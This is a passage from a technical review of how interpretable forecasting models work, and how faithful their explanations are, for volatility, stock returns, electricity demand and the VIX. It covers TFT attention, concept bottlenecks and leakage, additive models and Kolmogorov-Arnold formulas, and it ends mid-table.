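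For the S&P 500, the distance peaked in periods of high volatility, including the 2008 financial crisis. The weights were roughly equal in calm periods and larger around sharp changes in trend in turbulent ones. This suggests that the network calculates its forecasts differently in a crisis, which a risk manager would want to know. However, the plot covers 2001 to 2015, the period used for training, and a risk manager can see high volatility without a neural network. The distance would be more useful if it rose before volatility did or identified dates on which the forecasts were unreliable, but Lim and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

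### What the variable weights add

The table shows the variable-selection weights on the volatility test data. The low and high columns are the 10th and 90th percentiles across forecasts.

| Group | Variable | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Region | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Past | Realized volatility | 0.620 | 0.647 | 0.714 |
| Past | Daily return | 0.078 | 0.158 | 0.178 |
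| Past | Days since start | 0.093 | 0.098 | 0.142 |
| Past | Week of year | 0.022 | 0.057 | 0.068 |
| Future | Day of month | 0.069 | 0.635 | 0.913 |
| Future | Day of week | 0.019 | 0.072 | 0.299 |
| Future | Month | 0.008 | 0.055 | 0.713 |

Among past inputs, realized volatility has by far the largest weight. A risk manager would expect this, but it is still reassuring, because a volatility model that relied mainly on the day of the week would be suspect. The weight on returns, 0.158, is less informative because it has no sign. It doesn't show whether the TFT learned what traders already know, that volatility tends to rise after prices fall.

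Region received a weight of 1.000 because it was the only fixed input and the weights in a group must add up to 1. It would have received that weight even if it had no effect on the forecast. The day of the month has a median weight of 0.635, almost as large as that of past volatility, but it was weighted only against other calendar variables and the day count. Lim and colleagues suggest that its weight may reflect turn-of-the-month effects in markets. That is possible, but the weight can't show whether calendar inputs matter much to the forecast. The weight also varies widely, from 0.069 to 0.913, so the median describes few individual forecasts well.

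Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, tested the TFT's variable weights on artificial electricity-load data. They generated the data from a known formula so they could calculate each input's true importance. The TFT predicted these data as accurately as an ordinary transformer, but neither its past weights nor its future weights nor any weighted sum of the two resembled the true importances. Two inputs that were pure noise also received weights above zero, which is partly unavoidable because these weights can't be exactly zero.

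The comparison is limited because the true importances describe the data rather than the network, and because Hertel and colleagues were presenting a rival method. Still, someone who used the TFT's weights to learn which inputs mattered in these data would have been misled. Zheng and colleagues observe that developers usually judge forecasting models like the TFT by their errors and rarely test the exposed weights. In Zheng and colleagues' own tests, the built-in explanations had poor faithfulness.

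### Large weights with small effects

The attention formula multiplies each weight by a value, and the plots show only the weights. Suppose Monday has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, while Tuesday has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5:

| Day | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Tuesday | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.59 |

Tuesday supplies 85% of the output, although an attention plot would highlight Monday. Multiplying each weight by the size of its value would show Tuesday's larger contribution, but not its direction. If Tuesday's value were −5, its contribution would lower the output by 0.5. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, looked for this problem in models that classify text or answer questions about images. They removed the input with the largest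 weight and checked whether the model became less confident in its answer, as it should if the input had supported that answer. Often it became more confident. Raw attention weights were among the worst of the nine methods tested, and multiplying them by the size of the values didn't solve the problem. Methods that combined attention with gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes, did much better.

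Each position also contains information from other positions. Suppose a simple recurrent network calculates its state each day as half that day's reading plus half the previous day's state. If attention puts all its weight on Friday, 50% of the output comes from Friday's reading, 25% from Thursday's, 12.5% from Wednesday's, and the rest from earlier days. The TFT's LSTM also mixes days, in a more complicated way that changes with the data, so an attention weight for a date applies to a summary of the period up to that date.

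### The dispute over attention in language models

Natural language processing researchers debated these problems in 2019. Their experiments predate today's large language models and mostly used LSTMs that classified texts, but they are still the standard reference for claims about attention. The TFT has a similar structure, with attention on top of an LSTM.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. To check agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradients and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with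 gradients and about 0.3 with deletion. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose because the LSTM combines information from different words.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained models while leaving everything else fixed. For one negative review, the word "waste" had a large weight, which looks like a sensible explanation of the prediction. But they found other weights that emphasized "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. There were exceptions, such as hospital notes about diabetic patients, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and changing the weights did change the prediction.

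Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set individual attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest. Removing the item with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, so the weights carried some information. But in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the data set, neither removal changed the model's decision. They also removed items one by one, in order of either attention weight or gradient, until the decision changed. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which again points to mixing as a cause.

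Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the evidence on rankings but objected to the altered weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so weights inserted afterwards don't belong to any model that training would produce. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the original one false.

In their own experiments, they first tested whether the models needed attention at all by retraining each one with equal weights on all words. On two news data sets the accuracy score hardly fell, for example from 0.964 to 0.960, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes data set it fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the weights did matter there.

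Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while using attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. They found such "adversaries", but the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had constructed separately for each text. To test whether the adversaries' weights were as good as the originals, they gave various sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. The table shows the network's accuracy scores, where 1 is perfect.

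| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned for itself, and the adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. Trained attention therefore picks out words that are useful for the task, but this does not show that those words determined the LSTM's output. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say the adversaries should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation in attention.

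The language results may not fully carry over to volatility. A classifier's output is bounded between 0 and 1, so large internal changes can leave a confident prediction almost unchanged, whereas a volatility forecast has no upper bound. But a volatility forecast is still a single number that many combinations of weights could produce. The equal-weights test would be especially informative for the TFT, because its attention on volatility is already nearly even on average. If the TFT predicted volatility equally well with equal weights, its attention plots would explain nothing about those forecasts. Lim and colleagues ran a related ablation, replacing the attention weights with a learned table that stays the same for every forecast. This raised the average loss across their data sets, but a learned table can still favour some days over others, so the ablation did not test equal weights.

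Work on newer language models gives similar reasons for caution. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why models sometimes use a word after being told not to. Attention to the forbidden word was almost the same when the models broke the instruction (0.011) as when they followed it (0.012). The paper describes attention as a "routing" signal, which shows where information can flow but not how the model uses it.

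### Attention and the timing of peak electricity demand

Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026), in *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*, tested whether a forecaster's attention weights show when it predicts peak demand. Their network predicts electricity demand in Panama for the next 24 hours. It converts the past 168 hours of demand into an image, summarizes the image as a vector, and uses that vector as the query for an attention layer over the 24 future hours, each described by 12 weather values and three calendar values. A user who sees a large weight on 3 p.m. might conclude that the network predicts peak demand at that hour.

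Akamatsu and Yamanaka compared the hour with the largest attention weight to the hour of highest demand on each day of January 2019.

| Method | Median error in peak time | Exact hour |
|---|---|---|
| Network's forecast | 0 hours | 51.6% |
| Same hour as a week earlier | 0 hours | 51.6% |
| Hour with most attention | 5 hours | 0% |

The forecast's peak was closer to the true peak than the hour with the most attention on 27 days and farther from it on two, with two ties. Because that hour could be a poor summary if the weights are nearly flat, the study also added up the weights within one hour of the true peak. The total was only 1.16 times what equal weights would give, and 1.11 times around the network's own predicted peak.

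Yet the attention pattern was consistent across days, with an average correlation of 0.83 between each day's pattern and the overall average. It also depended on the weather inputs, since the weights became almost equal when Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced the future weather values with their training averages. The pattern gave little information about when demand would peak, even though many users would take its stability and its response to the inputs as signs of a good explanation.

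They repeated the analysis with three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, using the 30 days available for all three.

| Run | Median error, forecast | Median error, attention | Days forecast closer | Days attention closer | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 hours | 4.5 hours | 26 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 hours | 6.0 hours | 25 | 2 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0 hours | 1.0 hour | 22 | 2 | 0.89 |

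The forecast beat attention in every run, but by widely varying margins. Someone who had seen only run 2 might have concluded that attention locates the peak fairly well. Anyone interpreting the TFT's behaviour around 2008 should therefore check whether it recurs after retraining.

Akamatsu and Yamanaka are careful not to overgeneralize their result, which comes from one data set and one unusual architecture. The 31 days aren't independent, because neighbouring days share much of their history. The network also received the actual future weather, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, and replacing the weather with averages may have created inputs unlike any in the training data. The network uses one query for all 24 hours, so nothing in the design ties the weight on an hour to the demand forecast for that hour. The weather at noon might be the best guide to demand at 3 p.m., and a large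 weight on noon would then be reasonable.

The study therefore rules out one interpretation but does not show that the network ignores the hours with large weights. To test whether it does, a researcher would have to change the weather data for those hours and measure how much the forecast changes. The same test would work for the TFT. A researcher could replace the volatility readings on the days that gain weight in a crisis and, separately, on an equal number of other days, then compare the changes in the forecast.

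## Named concepts: forecasting stock returns through analysts' expectations

Attention weights can mislead because information also reaches the forecast by other routes. A concept bottleneck removes those routes by making the network first predict a set of named quantities, called concepts, and then calculate its forecast from the predicted concepts alone. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* (Kim, Jeong and Jang, 2025, draft revised April 2026) uses this design to forecast the returns of US shares, with stock analysts' opinions as the concepts. Every node in the middle layer has a name, unlike the Fuzzformer's clusters, but the name helps a reader only if the node contains what the name suggests.

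### How a concept bottleneck works

The model consists of two functions:

concepts = g(inputs)

forecast = f(concepts)

In a model that identifies birds, g might estimate from a photograph whether the wings are black, and f would then predict the species from a list of such estimates. If g gets the wings wrong, a person can correct that concept and rerun f, which researchers call an intervention. This lets users check whether the model relies on its concepts.

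Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the two functions. In independent training, g learns to predict the recorded concepts, f learns to predict the outcome from the recorded concepts, and the developer connects them afterwards. In sequential training, f learns from g's predictions instead. In joint training, both learn at once by minimizing a combined loss:

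loss = error in the outcome + λ × error in the concepts

A larger λ makes the middle layer match the recorded concepts more closely. With λ = 0, training does nothing to make the nodes match their labels, and the model is an ordinary neural network.

### The consensus-bottleneck model

Analysts at brokerage firms publish earnings forecasts and recommendations to buy or sell. Kim and colleagues use nine variables that summarize these opinions for each company, together called the analyst consensus. They include the average forecast of earnings per share, the disagreement among forecasts, and the latest change in recommendations.

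The model's inputs are 114 facts about a company, such as its past returns and accounting ratios, and 123 macroeconomic series. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, first reduces the macroeconomic series to 32 numbers. A network with two hidden layers then predicts the nine consensus variables. The real consensus is not among the inputs and serves only as a training target. The last stage is a linear formula, because a second complex network would only turn one black box into two:

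forecast return = a + b₁ × concept₁ + … + b₉ × concept₉

Kim and colleagues rank companies on each consensus variable, scaling the ranks from −1 for the lowest to +1 for the highest. They train the two stages jointly and average the results of ten networks.

The table below shows how a user could read a forecast of the next twelve months' return above the Treasury bill rate. The node values in the table are invented. The coefficients come from a regression that Kim and colleagues ran on the node values of the model with λ = 1, using training data.

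| Node | Value | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast earnings per share | +0.30 | +0.317 | +9.5% |
| Disagreement among forecasts | −0.10 | −0.626 | +6.3% |
| Change in recommendation | +0.02 | −3.908 | −7.8% |
| Six other nodes | 0 | | 0% |
| Total | | | +8.0% |

The user would conclude that high expected earnings and agreement among analysts raised the forecast, while a slightly favourable change in recommendations lowered it. The regression only approximates the model, because each of the ten networks has its own coefficients. Calculating each node's contribution in every network and averaging the ten results would give an exact account, and is easy to do.

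### Accuracy at different horizons

The data consist of 605,722 monthly observations of 4,683 companies from January 1994 to December 2023. Kim and colleagues trained the first model on data up to 2010, used the next two years to choose when to stop training, and tested it on the year after that. They then repeated the process, extending the training period by a year each time, for ten test years in all.

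They measure accuracy by R², which compares the squared errors with those of a forecast of zero:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) ÷ (sum of squared actual returns)

For annual returns, the R² is 7.63% with λ = 0 and peaks at 10.46% with λ = 0.3. Tying the middle layer to analysts' opinions therefore improved the forecasts, which contradicts the common assumption that readable structure reduces accuracy. Kim and colleagues suggest that the concepts make the network less likely to learn accidental patterns.

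A forecast of zero is an easy benchmark to beat when share prices are generally rising. If annual returns average 10% with a standard deviation of 40%, always forecasting 10% gives an R² of 0.10² ÷ (0.10² + 0.40²) = 5.9% against that benchmark. Some of the model's R² could come from a similar effect.

The portfolio test avoids this problem because it compares shares with each other. Each month, Kim and colleagues bought the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest, giving larger companies more weight. The average monthly log return rose from 1.53% with λ = 0 to 2.20% with λ = 0.3, and the annualized Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its volatility) rose from 1.10 to 1.44. Monthly turnover was about 60%, but after trading costs of 0.75% the Sharpe ratio was still 0.77 with λ = 0 and 1.11 with λ = 0.3.

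Other features of the experiment make the size of the gain uncertain. The ten test years contain only ten separate annual returns for the market as a whole. Kim and colleagues also compressed the macroeconomic data to 32 numbers because that gave the best out-of-sample results, so the test data influenced the design. With λ = 0.3, the R² falls to 3.70% with 16 numbers, 4.44% with 64 and −7.86% with eight. Training on the consensus still raises the R² by about three percentage points with 16 or 64 numbers, but lowers it with eight.

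The benefit also depends on the horizon. The table gives the R² for returns at three values of λ.

| Horizon | λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.72% | 0.41% | −0.03% |
| Three months | 3.37% | 3.35% | 3.95% |
| Six months | 4.34% | 6.56% | 5.95% |
| Twelve months | 7.63% | 10.46% | 9.37% |

At one month, making the model more interpretable makes it less accurate, and with λ = 1 it does slightly worse than forecasting zero. Kim and colleagues explain that analysts look several quarters ahead, so their opinions reflect slow-moving fundamentals and are little help with the noise of a single month. The same λ also constrains the model more at short horizons, because monthly returns vary much less than annual ones, so the return error is smaller and the concept error makes up more of the loss. But even λ = 0.1 reduces the monthly R² to 0.32%, so a user who needs monthly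 forecasts would have to give up some accuracy to have the readable layer.

### How well the nodes match their labels

Kim and colleagues use the same R² formula to measure how closely each node matches the real consensus variable. These are the results for the annual model on test data.

| Node | Match, λ = 0.3 | Match, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast earnings per share | 50.96% | 71.43% |
| Disagreement among forecasts | 27.25% | 39.06% |
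| Analyst optimism | 24.97% | 37.24% |
| Analyst value | 22.22% | 35.45% |
| Earnings forecast revisions | 9.81% | 16.18% |
| Long-term versus short-term forecasts | 5.91% | 9.12% |
| Latest forecast revision | 3.21% | 4.97% |
| Change in forecast and accruals | 2.92% | 4.62% |
| Change in recommendation | −0.25% | −0.16% |
| Average | 16.33% | 24.21% |

The most accurate model is therefore not the most readable one. The model with an R² of 10.46% for returns has an average match of only 16.33%, while the model with λ = 1 has an average match of 24.21% and an R² for returns of 9.37%.

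The label "forecast earnings per share" is reasonably accurate, but "change in recommendation" is wrong. The node with that label predicts real changes in recommendations slightly worse than always guessing the middle rank would, yet it has the largest coefficient in the regression. This is partly because the node varies little, but its t-statistic of −6.67 is also the largest of the nine in magnitude, so the forecasts do seem to depend on it. The coefficient's sign is also misleading, because higher values of the node went with lower returns, while real improvements in recommendations went with higher returns.

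Suppose the user in the earlier example learns that the company's true rank for changes in recommendation is +0.5 and corrects the node from 0.02 to 0.5. The node's contribution changes from −7.8% to −195%, and the forecast falls to about −180%, which is impossible because a share cannot lose more than 100% of its value. The linear stage has learned to use tiny movements in this node that are unrelated to recommendations.

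Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the nodes are not one-to-one reconstructions of analysts' beliefs. They advise users to consider a node's match together with its coefficient and to treat coefficients on poorly matched nodes with caution. This advice is sensible, but it leaves part of the forecast unexplained. In the example, the badly labelled node almost halves the forecast, from 15.8% to 8.0%.

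### Concept leakage

Leakage occurs when a predicted concept contains information that the recorded concept does not. For example, a network might score "black wings" at 0.91 for one bird and 0.97 for another. Both scores mean "yes", but the second stage can use the difference to identify the species. Joint training encourages this because any extra information in the nodes can reduce the error in the outcome.

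Parisini and colleagues demonstrate it with two yes-or-no concepts and an outcome that is "yes" if either concept is true. With λ = 1, the node for the first concept already contained information about the second concept and the outcome. With λ = 0.01, its values were closer to the outcome than to the concept it was labeled with. Someone reading the node would often think the first concept was present when only the second was.

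Leakage can occur even if the concepts are irrelevant to the task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that graded concept scores contained much more information than the concepts themselves, and that adding random concepts increased the leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes this to the scores compressing the original data while preserving some of its structure, which a second stage can then learn from.

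Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. Concept-task leakage means that a node carries more information about the outcome than the recorded concept does, and interconcept leakage means that it carries more about another concept. An explanation can score low on both and still be unfaithful. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which compares four designs on images, an ordinary concept bottleneck had a concept-task leakage of 0.0523 and an energy-based model had 0.0017. The energy-based model's leakage was low because it predicted the outcome from the image and not from its concepts.

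The consensus model shows a pattern that resembles concept-task leakage. In regressions on training data, the nine real consensus variables accounted for 0.40% of the variation in annual returns, while the nine nodes accounted for 8.35%. Kim and colleagues see this as a strength, arguing that the network removes noise and bias from analysts' opinions and keeps the part that matters for prices. This is possible, because published forecasts are biased and an estimate from fundamentals might represent informed opinion better. But the comparison favours the nodes, because they were trained on the same returns that the regression uses.

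An ablation provides evidence for leakage. When Kim and colleagues removed the autoencoder that compresses the macroeconomic data, the nodes matched the real consensus about as well as before, but the R² for annual returns declined as λ rose, becoming negative at moderate values. The nodes had apparently lost information about returns that they didn't need for matching the consensus, possibly information about the whole market. The real consensus variables rank companies within each month, so their average is always close to zero and can't indicate whether the market will rise. The nodes' average can vary, so it could carry that information.

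### Remedies, and a defence of leakage

The strictest remedy combines independent training with yes-or-no concepts. Such a model has no leakage by Parisini and colleagues' definition, because g never learns from the outcome and rounding removes the graded scores. Training the consensus model independently would mean fitting its linear stage to the real consensus. The regression on real consensus variables nearly does this, and its 0.40% suggests that little forecasting power would remain.

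A larger λ is a milder remedy, but it can't make the match perfect. Even when Kim and colleagues trained the network only to predict the consensus, the average match was 30.30%. Analysts know things missing from the 237 predictors, and changes in recommendations remained unpredictable. Dropping the badly matched nodes and retraining would at least show how much the forecasts depend on them.

Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, which improves accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that these models may be less interpretable than ordinary bottlenecks because a vector can hold more leaked information.

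Developers can also test for leakage directly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes starting with the concepts whose true values are least related to the outcome. If a simple classifier predicts the outcome better from the learned versions of these concepts than from their true values, the learned versions contain leaked information. The test would suit the consensus model because it has a recorded value for every node.

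*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal. A list of concepts rarely contains everything that matters for the outcome, so a model without leakage will often be inaccurate. In an experiment on bird photographs, removing concepts from the list did the most harm to models that limit leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and still responds properly when a user corrects its concepts, and proposes training models to predict well after such corrections.

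Nine analyst variables certainly don't cover everything that moves share prices, so a useful forecast may need extra information. But Espinosa Zarlenga's standard still requires corrections to work, and the hypothetical correction above suggests that the recommendation node would fail. A more transparent design might put the extra information in a separate node labelled "other". The user would then see how much of each forecast the named concepts don't explain, although a separate node wouldn't by itself stop extra information from leaking into the named ones.

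### Semantic alignment

In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) argue that all forecasting models should work with the user's concepts. They distinguish structural opacity, where people can't follow the computation, from semantic opacity, where people can't relate it to the terms they think in. For example, an engineer who monitors a machine thinks about overheating and wear. The engineer could easily follow a linear formula on unnamed internal numbers, but wouldn't learn anything about overheating or wear from it.

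Their remedy, semantic alignment, has two definitions, the first of which concerns variables. At every moment, the model's internal variable must equal the user's concept, given the data observed so far. If the model also predicts the concept's future values, those must match too. Otherwise a variable that starts as "thermal stress" could gradually come to represent something else as the model projects it forward.

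Under the second definition, the relations between variables must belong to a set that the user accepts. For example, the engineer might require that accumulated heat damage never decreases. A model needs both kinds of alignment, since the right concepts could still interact in ways that nobody can understand.

The last stage of the consensus model satisfies the second definition if the user accepts linear formulas. The model doesn't satisfy the first, which requires equality, because even its best node has a match of only 71%. The match can also change over time. In the version that Kim and colleagues trained only on the consensus, the average match over all nine nodes stayed between 27% and 32%, but the match for long-term versus short-term forecasts fell from 19.92% in 2014 to 2.97% in 2022. That label was almost meaningless by 2022, so a user could not have relied on a check made in 2014.

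De Felice and colleagues consider post-hoc methods inadequate because these methods address only structural opacity. A score for "time step 47" leaves the user to work out what happened then and why it matters. Like Rudin, De Felice and colleagues distrust simpler models that imitate a network, and they warn that an explanation written by a language model can use the right financial terms without any connection to the forecast. They accept that post-hoc methods can help find false correlations or suggest new concepts, but argue that no separate explanation can guarantee that the network uses the patterns described.

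A bottleneck with leakage also lacks that guarantee. Its arithmetic is exact, but a user who trusts the label "change in recommendation" is misled as badly as one who trusts a wrong attribution. De Felice and colleagues recommend adding unnamed pathways to preserve accuracy when the concepts are incomplete, but they describe controlling leakage through these pathways as an open problem for time series.

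Concepts are also harder to agree on for markets than for machines. An engineer can define overheating as a temperature above a threshold. Two investors may both call a share "overvalued" while one compares its price with last year's earnings and the other with expected growth. De Felice and colleagues let each user set different constraints on how concepts interact, but they assume that a concept's meaning stays fixed. They also note that understanding financial series often depends on derived concepts that the raw data don't contain.

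Kim and colleagues largely avoid this difficulty by choosing concepts that databases already record. Anyone can look up the average earnings forecast for a company and compare it with the node's value. Concepts such as "investor fear" or "a fragile market" might explain more, but someone would first have to define them and label decades of data, and the resulting model would depend on the definitions chosen.

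## Curves and formulas: forecasting the VIX and corporate bond returns

A concept bottleneck has to learn its named quantities, and what it learns may not match the names. This problem doesn't arise when a model works directly with measured inputs, such as yesterday's VIX or a bond's maturity. Developers can then make the model readable by restricting how it combines those inputs. In an additive model, the forecast is a sum of curves, one per input, so readers can see each input's contribution on its curve. If the curves are simple enough, the whole model can be written as a one-line formula.

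### Additive models

An additive model has this form:

forecast = a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M)

Training fits each curve f to the data. If every curve is a straight line, the model is a linear formula. Because each curve depends on only one input, the model can't represent cases where one input changes the effect of another. For example, a long maturity might lower a bond's return only when the economy is uncertain. To represent such effects, developers often add a few interactions, which are surfaces that depend on two inputs.

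The table shows an invented forecast of one corporate bond's return over the next month. The credit spread is the bond's extra yield over government debt.

| Term | Input | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | +0.30% |
| Credit spread | 4 points | +0.40% |
| Maturity | 15 years | −0.05% |
| Maturity and uncertainty together | 15 years, high | −0.20% |
| Total | | +0.45% |

Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) call such models "glassbox" models in *InterpretML*. Their software package included the first implementation of the explainable boosting machine (EBM), now the best-known additive model. The EBM builds its curves from many small decision trees rather than a neural network. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes it as roughly matching the accuracy of leading black-box methods while giving exact explanations of individual predictions.

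### Neural additive models for time series

N-BEATS, a neural forecaster from 2019, has an interpretable version in which one part of the network produces a smooth trend, another produces a repeating seasonal pattern, and the forecast is their sum. A user can plot both parts, but ordinary opaque layers set the trend's slope, so the plot might show that the trend added 2% to a forecast without showing which past days were responsible. Share prices also rarely have a stable seasonal pattern to separate out.

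Splitting the forecast by input is harder for a time series. A model with a separate curve for each day and each series would need 720 curves for sixty days of a dozen series, and it still couldn't relate one day to another. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, reduce the number with a model called GATSM. It uses the same curve for a series on every day and multiplies the result by an attention weight for the day:

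contribution of one series on one day = attention weight of the day × curve value

If the weight is 0.3 and the curve value is −0.5, the contribution is −0.15. Showing contributions avoids two of the problems with plotting attention weights alone, because a contribution includes the value and its sign, and no LSTM mixes the days beforehand. But the network calculates the weight from all the series on several days, so a user can see that Tuesday's return lowered the forecast by 0.15 without knowing why Tuesday had a weight of 0.3.

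On eight data sets from fields such as energy, weather and medicine, none of them financial, GATSM had the best average rank, 3.4 against 4.1 for a transformer. But it did worse than the transformer on some tasks. For air quality, GATSM's R² was 0.583 and the transformer's was 0.711. Kim, Lee and Kim suggest that such gaps come from complicated interactions that transparent models can't capture.

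Some of the air-quality curves also looked wrong. Predicted particle pollution fell once sulphur dioxide or ozone passed a certain level, although both are usually high when the air is dirty. The cause may be a shortage of data at those levels, or an interaction with another input. An opaque network could have learned the same relation without anyone noticing. But an odd-looking curve isn't enough to tell whether the model is wrong or has found something real.

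### From a network of curves to a formula

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), a design from 2024, adds curves together repeatedly, whereas an additive model does so only once. Each connection applies its own learned curve, and each node sums the results and passes the total on to further curves. An ordinary network has a single number on each connection and the same fixed curve at every node.

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks are named after two mathematicians who proved that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded range can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. For example, the product of two positive numbers x and y is exp(ln x + ln y), which uses three curves and one sum. However, the curves can be extremely jagged, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a readable network.

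Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Forecasting VIX using interpretable Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, turn such a network into a formula for the next day's VIX in four steps:

1. They train the network with flexible curves, each pieced together from short polynomials.
2. They prune connections and nodes that have little effect on the output.
3. They replace each remaining curve with the closest function from a list. The list could include exponentials or sine waves.
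4. They refit the scale and offset of each function.

In the third step, the formula replaces the network and makes the forecasts itself, rather than explaining them after the fact. Rudin's objection to separate explanations therefore doesn't apply.

In the VIX study, the learned curves were almost straight in every case, even when Cho and colleagues raised the number of hidden nodes from two to ten or added a third layer. The list for the third step therefore contained only two functions, y = x and y = 0. A combination of linear functions is linear, so every final formula had to be linear. This restriction changed out-of-sample R² by at most 0.0005, and R² rose in seven of nine cases.

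### One formula and one forecast

The data run from January 2004 to December 2023. Cho and colleagues tried three sets of inputs:

- the VIX on each of the last five days
- the VIX one, five, ten and 21 days ago
- the latest VIX and its averages over the last five, 21 and 63 days

They combined each set with three ways of splitting the data by date, which makes nine set-ups. The training data begin in 2004 and end in 2015, 2017 or 2019. The next two years are for validation, and the rest are for testing.

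With the averages as inputs and training data up to 2019, the result was:

forecast = 0.8255 × (latest VIX) + 0.1292 × (week's average) + 0.0377 × (month's average) + 0.1025

Pruning removed the 63-day average from the formula. Suppose the VIX has just jumped to 30, with an average of 24 over the past week and 20 over the past month. The forecast is 24.77 + 3.10 + 0.75 + 0.10 = 28.72, a fall of 1.28 points.

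The latest VIX seems to supply 86% of this forecast. Rearranging the formula gives a different but equally exact account:

forecast change = 0.1292 × (week's average − latest) + 0.0377 × (month's average − latest) + 0.1025 − 0.0076 × (latest)

The three parts are now −0.78, −0.38 and −0.13. The first two, which represent a return towards recent averages, make up about 90% of the predicted fall. This second version is more useful to a trader who already knows that the VIX is at 30. Even with an exact formula, the reader has to choose which quantity to divide up.

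Cho and colleagues interpret these formulas as evidence that the VIX is mean-reverting, which usually means that it returns to a fixed long-run level. In the example formula, however, the VIX is pulled mostly towards its average over the past week. That average moves with the VIX, so the formula is much weaker evidence of a return to a fixed level.

### How much the formula adds

The table gives the mean squared error on the test data, in squared VIX points. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is an ordinary network of fully connected layers. The MLP and the LSTM use the third set of inputs, and this version of HAR uses the same set without the 63-day average. ARMA is a version of ARIMA that forecasts levels instead of changes.

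| Model | Test 2018–2023 | Test 2020–2023 | Test 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 4.530 | 5.213 | 1.971 |
| ARMA | 6.937 | 7.683 | 3.747 |
| ARIMA | 7.133 | 7.962 | 3.777 |
| HAR | 4.434 | 5.122 | 1.958 |
| MLP | 4.703 | 5.231 | 2.009 |
| LSTM | 4.971 | 5.327 | 1.933 |
| KAN, last five days | 4.398 | 5.071 | 1.970 |
| KAN, separate past days | 4.497 | 5.231 | 1.996 |
| KAN, averages | 4.396 | 5.076 | 1.958 |

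The KAN formulas beat the naive forecast in seven of the nine set-ups, the MLP in two and the LSTM in one. But an MLP with the last five days as inputs had the lowest error of all models in the second test period (5.021), and the LSTM in the table had the lowest in the third.

All these margins are small. The KAN with averages had errors 3.0%, 2.6% and 0.7% lower than the naive forecast's. The naive forecast already had an R² between 0.927 and 0.940, so an R² of 0.93 or 0.94 is at most a small improvement.

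The formula printed above adds even less to HAR. It has the same three inputs and the same shape, and differs only in how its coefficients were fitted. The KAN's error was 0.9% lower than HAR's in the first two test periods and 0.04% lower in the third. Cho and colleagues checked the forecasts for bias and for patterns in the errors, but didn't test whether the differences between models could be due to chance.

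The ARMA and ARIMA results look suspicious. With suitable coefficients, both models can come very close to the naive forecast, yet their errors were 47% to 92% higher than that forecast's. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the models being purely linear and lacking longer-range dependence or averages over several horizons. But the KAN formula based on the last five days is also linear and has no averages, and it did well. A problem in how they fitted or applied ARMA and ARIMA seems more likely.

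The experiment is useful evidence for HAR's assumption of straight lines, because the KAN could have learned curves and didn't. The evidence is strongest at ordinary levels of the VIX. Extreme levels are rare, so there is less data to show whether the lines should bend there.

### How stable the formula is

These are the three formulas with averages as inputs. The last two columns show the forecast for the earlier example and the resting level, which is the steady VIX at which a formula predicts no change.

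| Training data | Latest | Week | Month | Constant | Forecast | Resting level |
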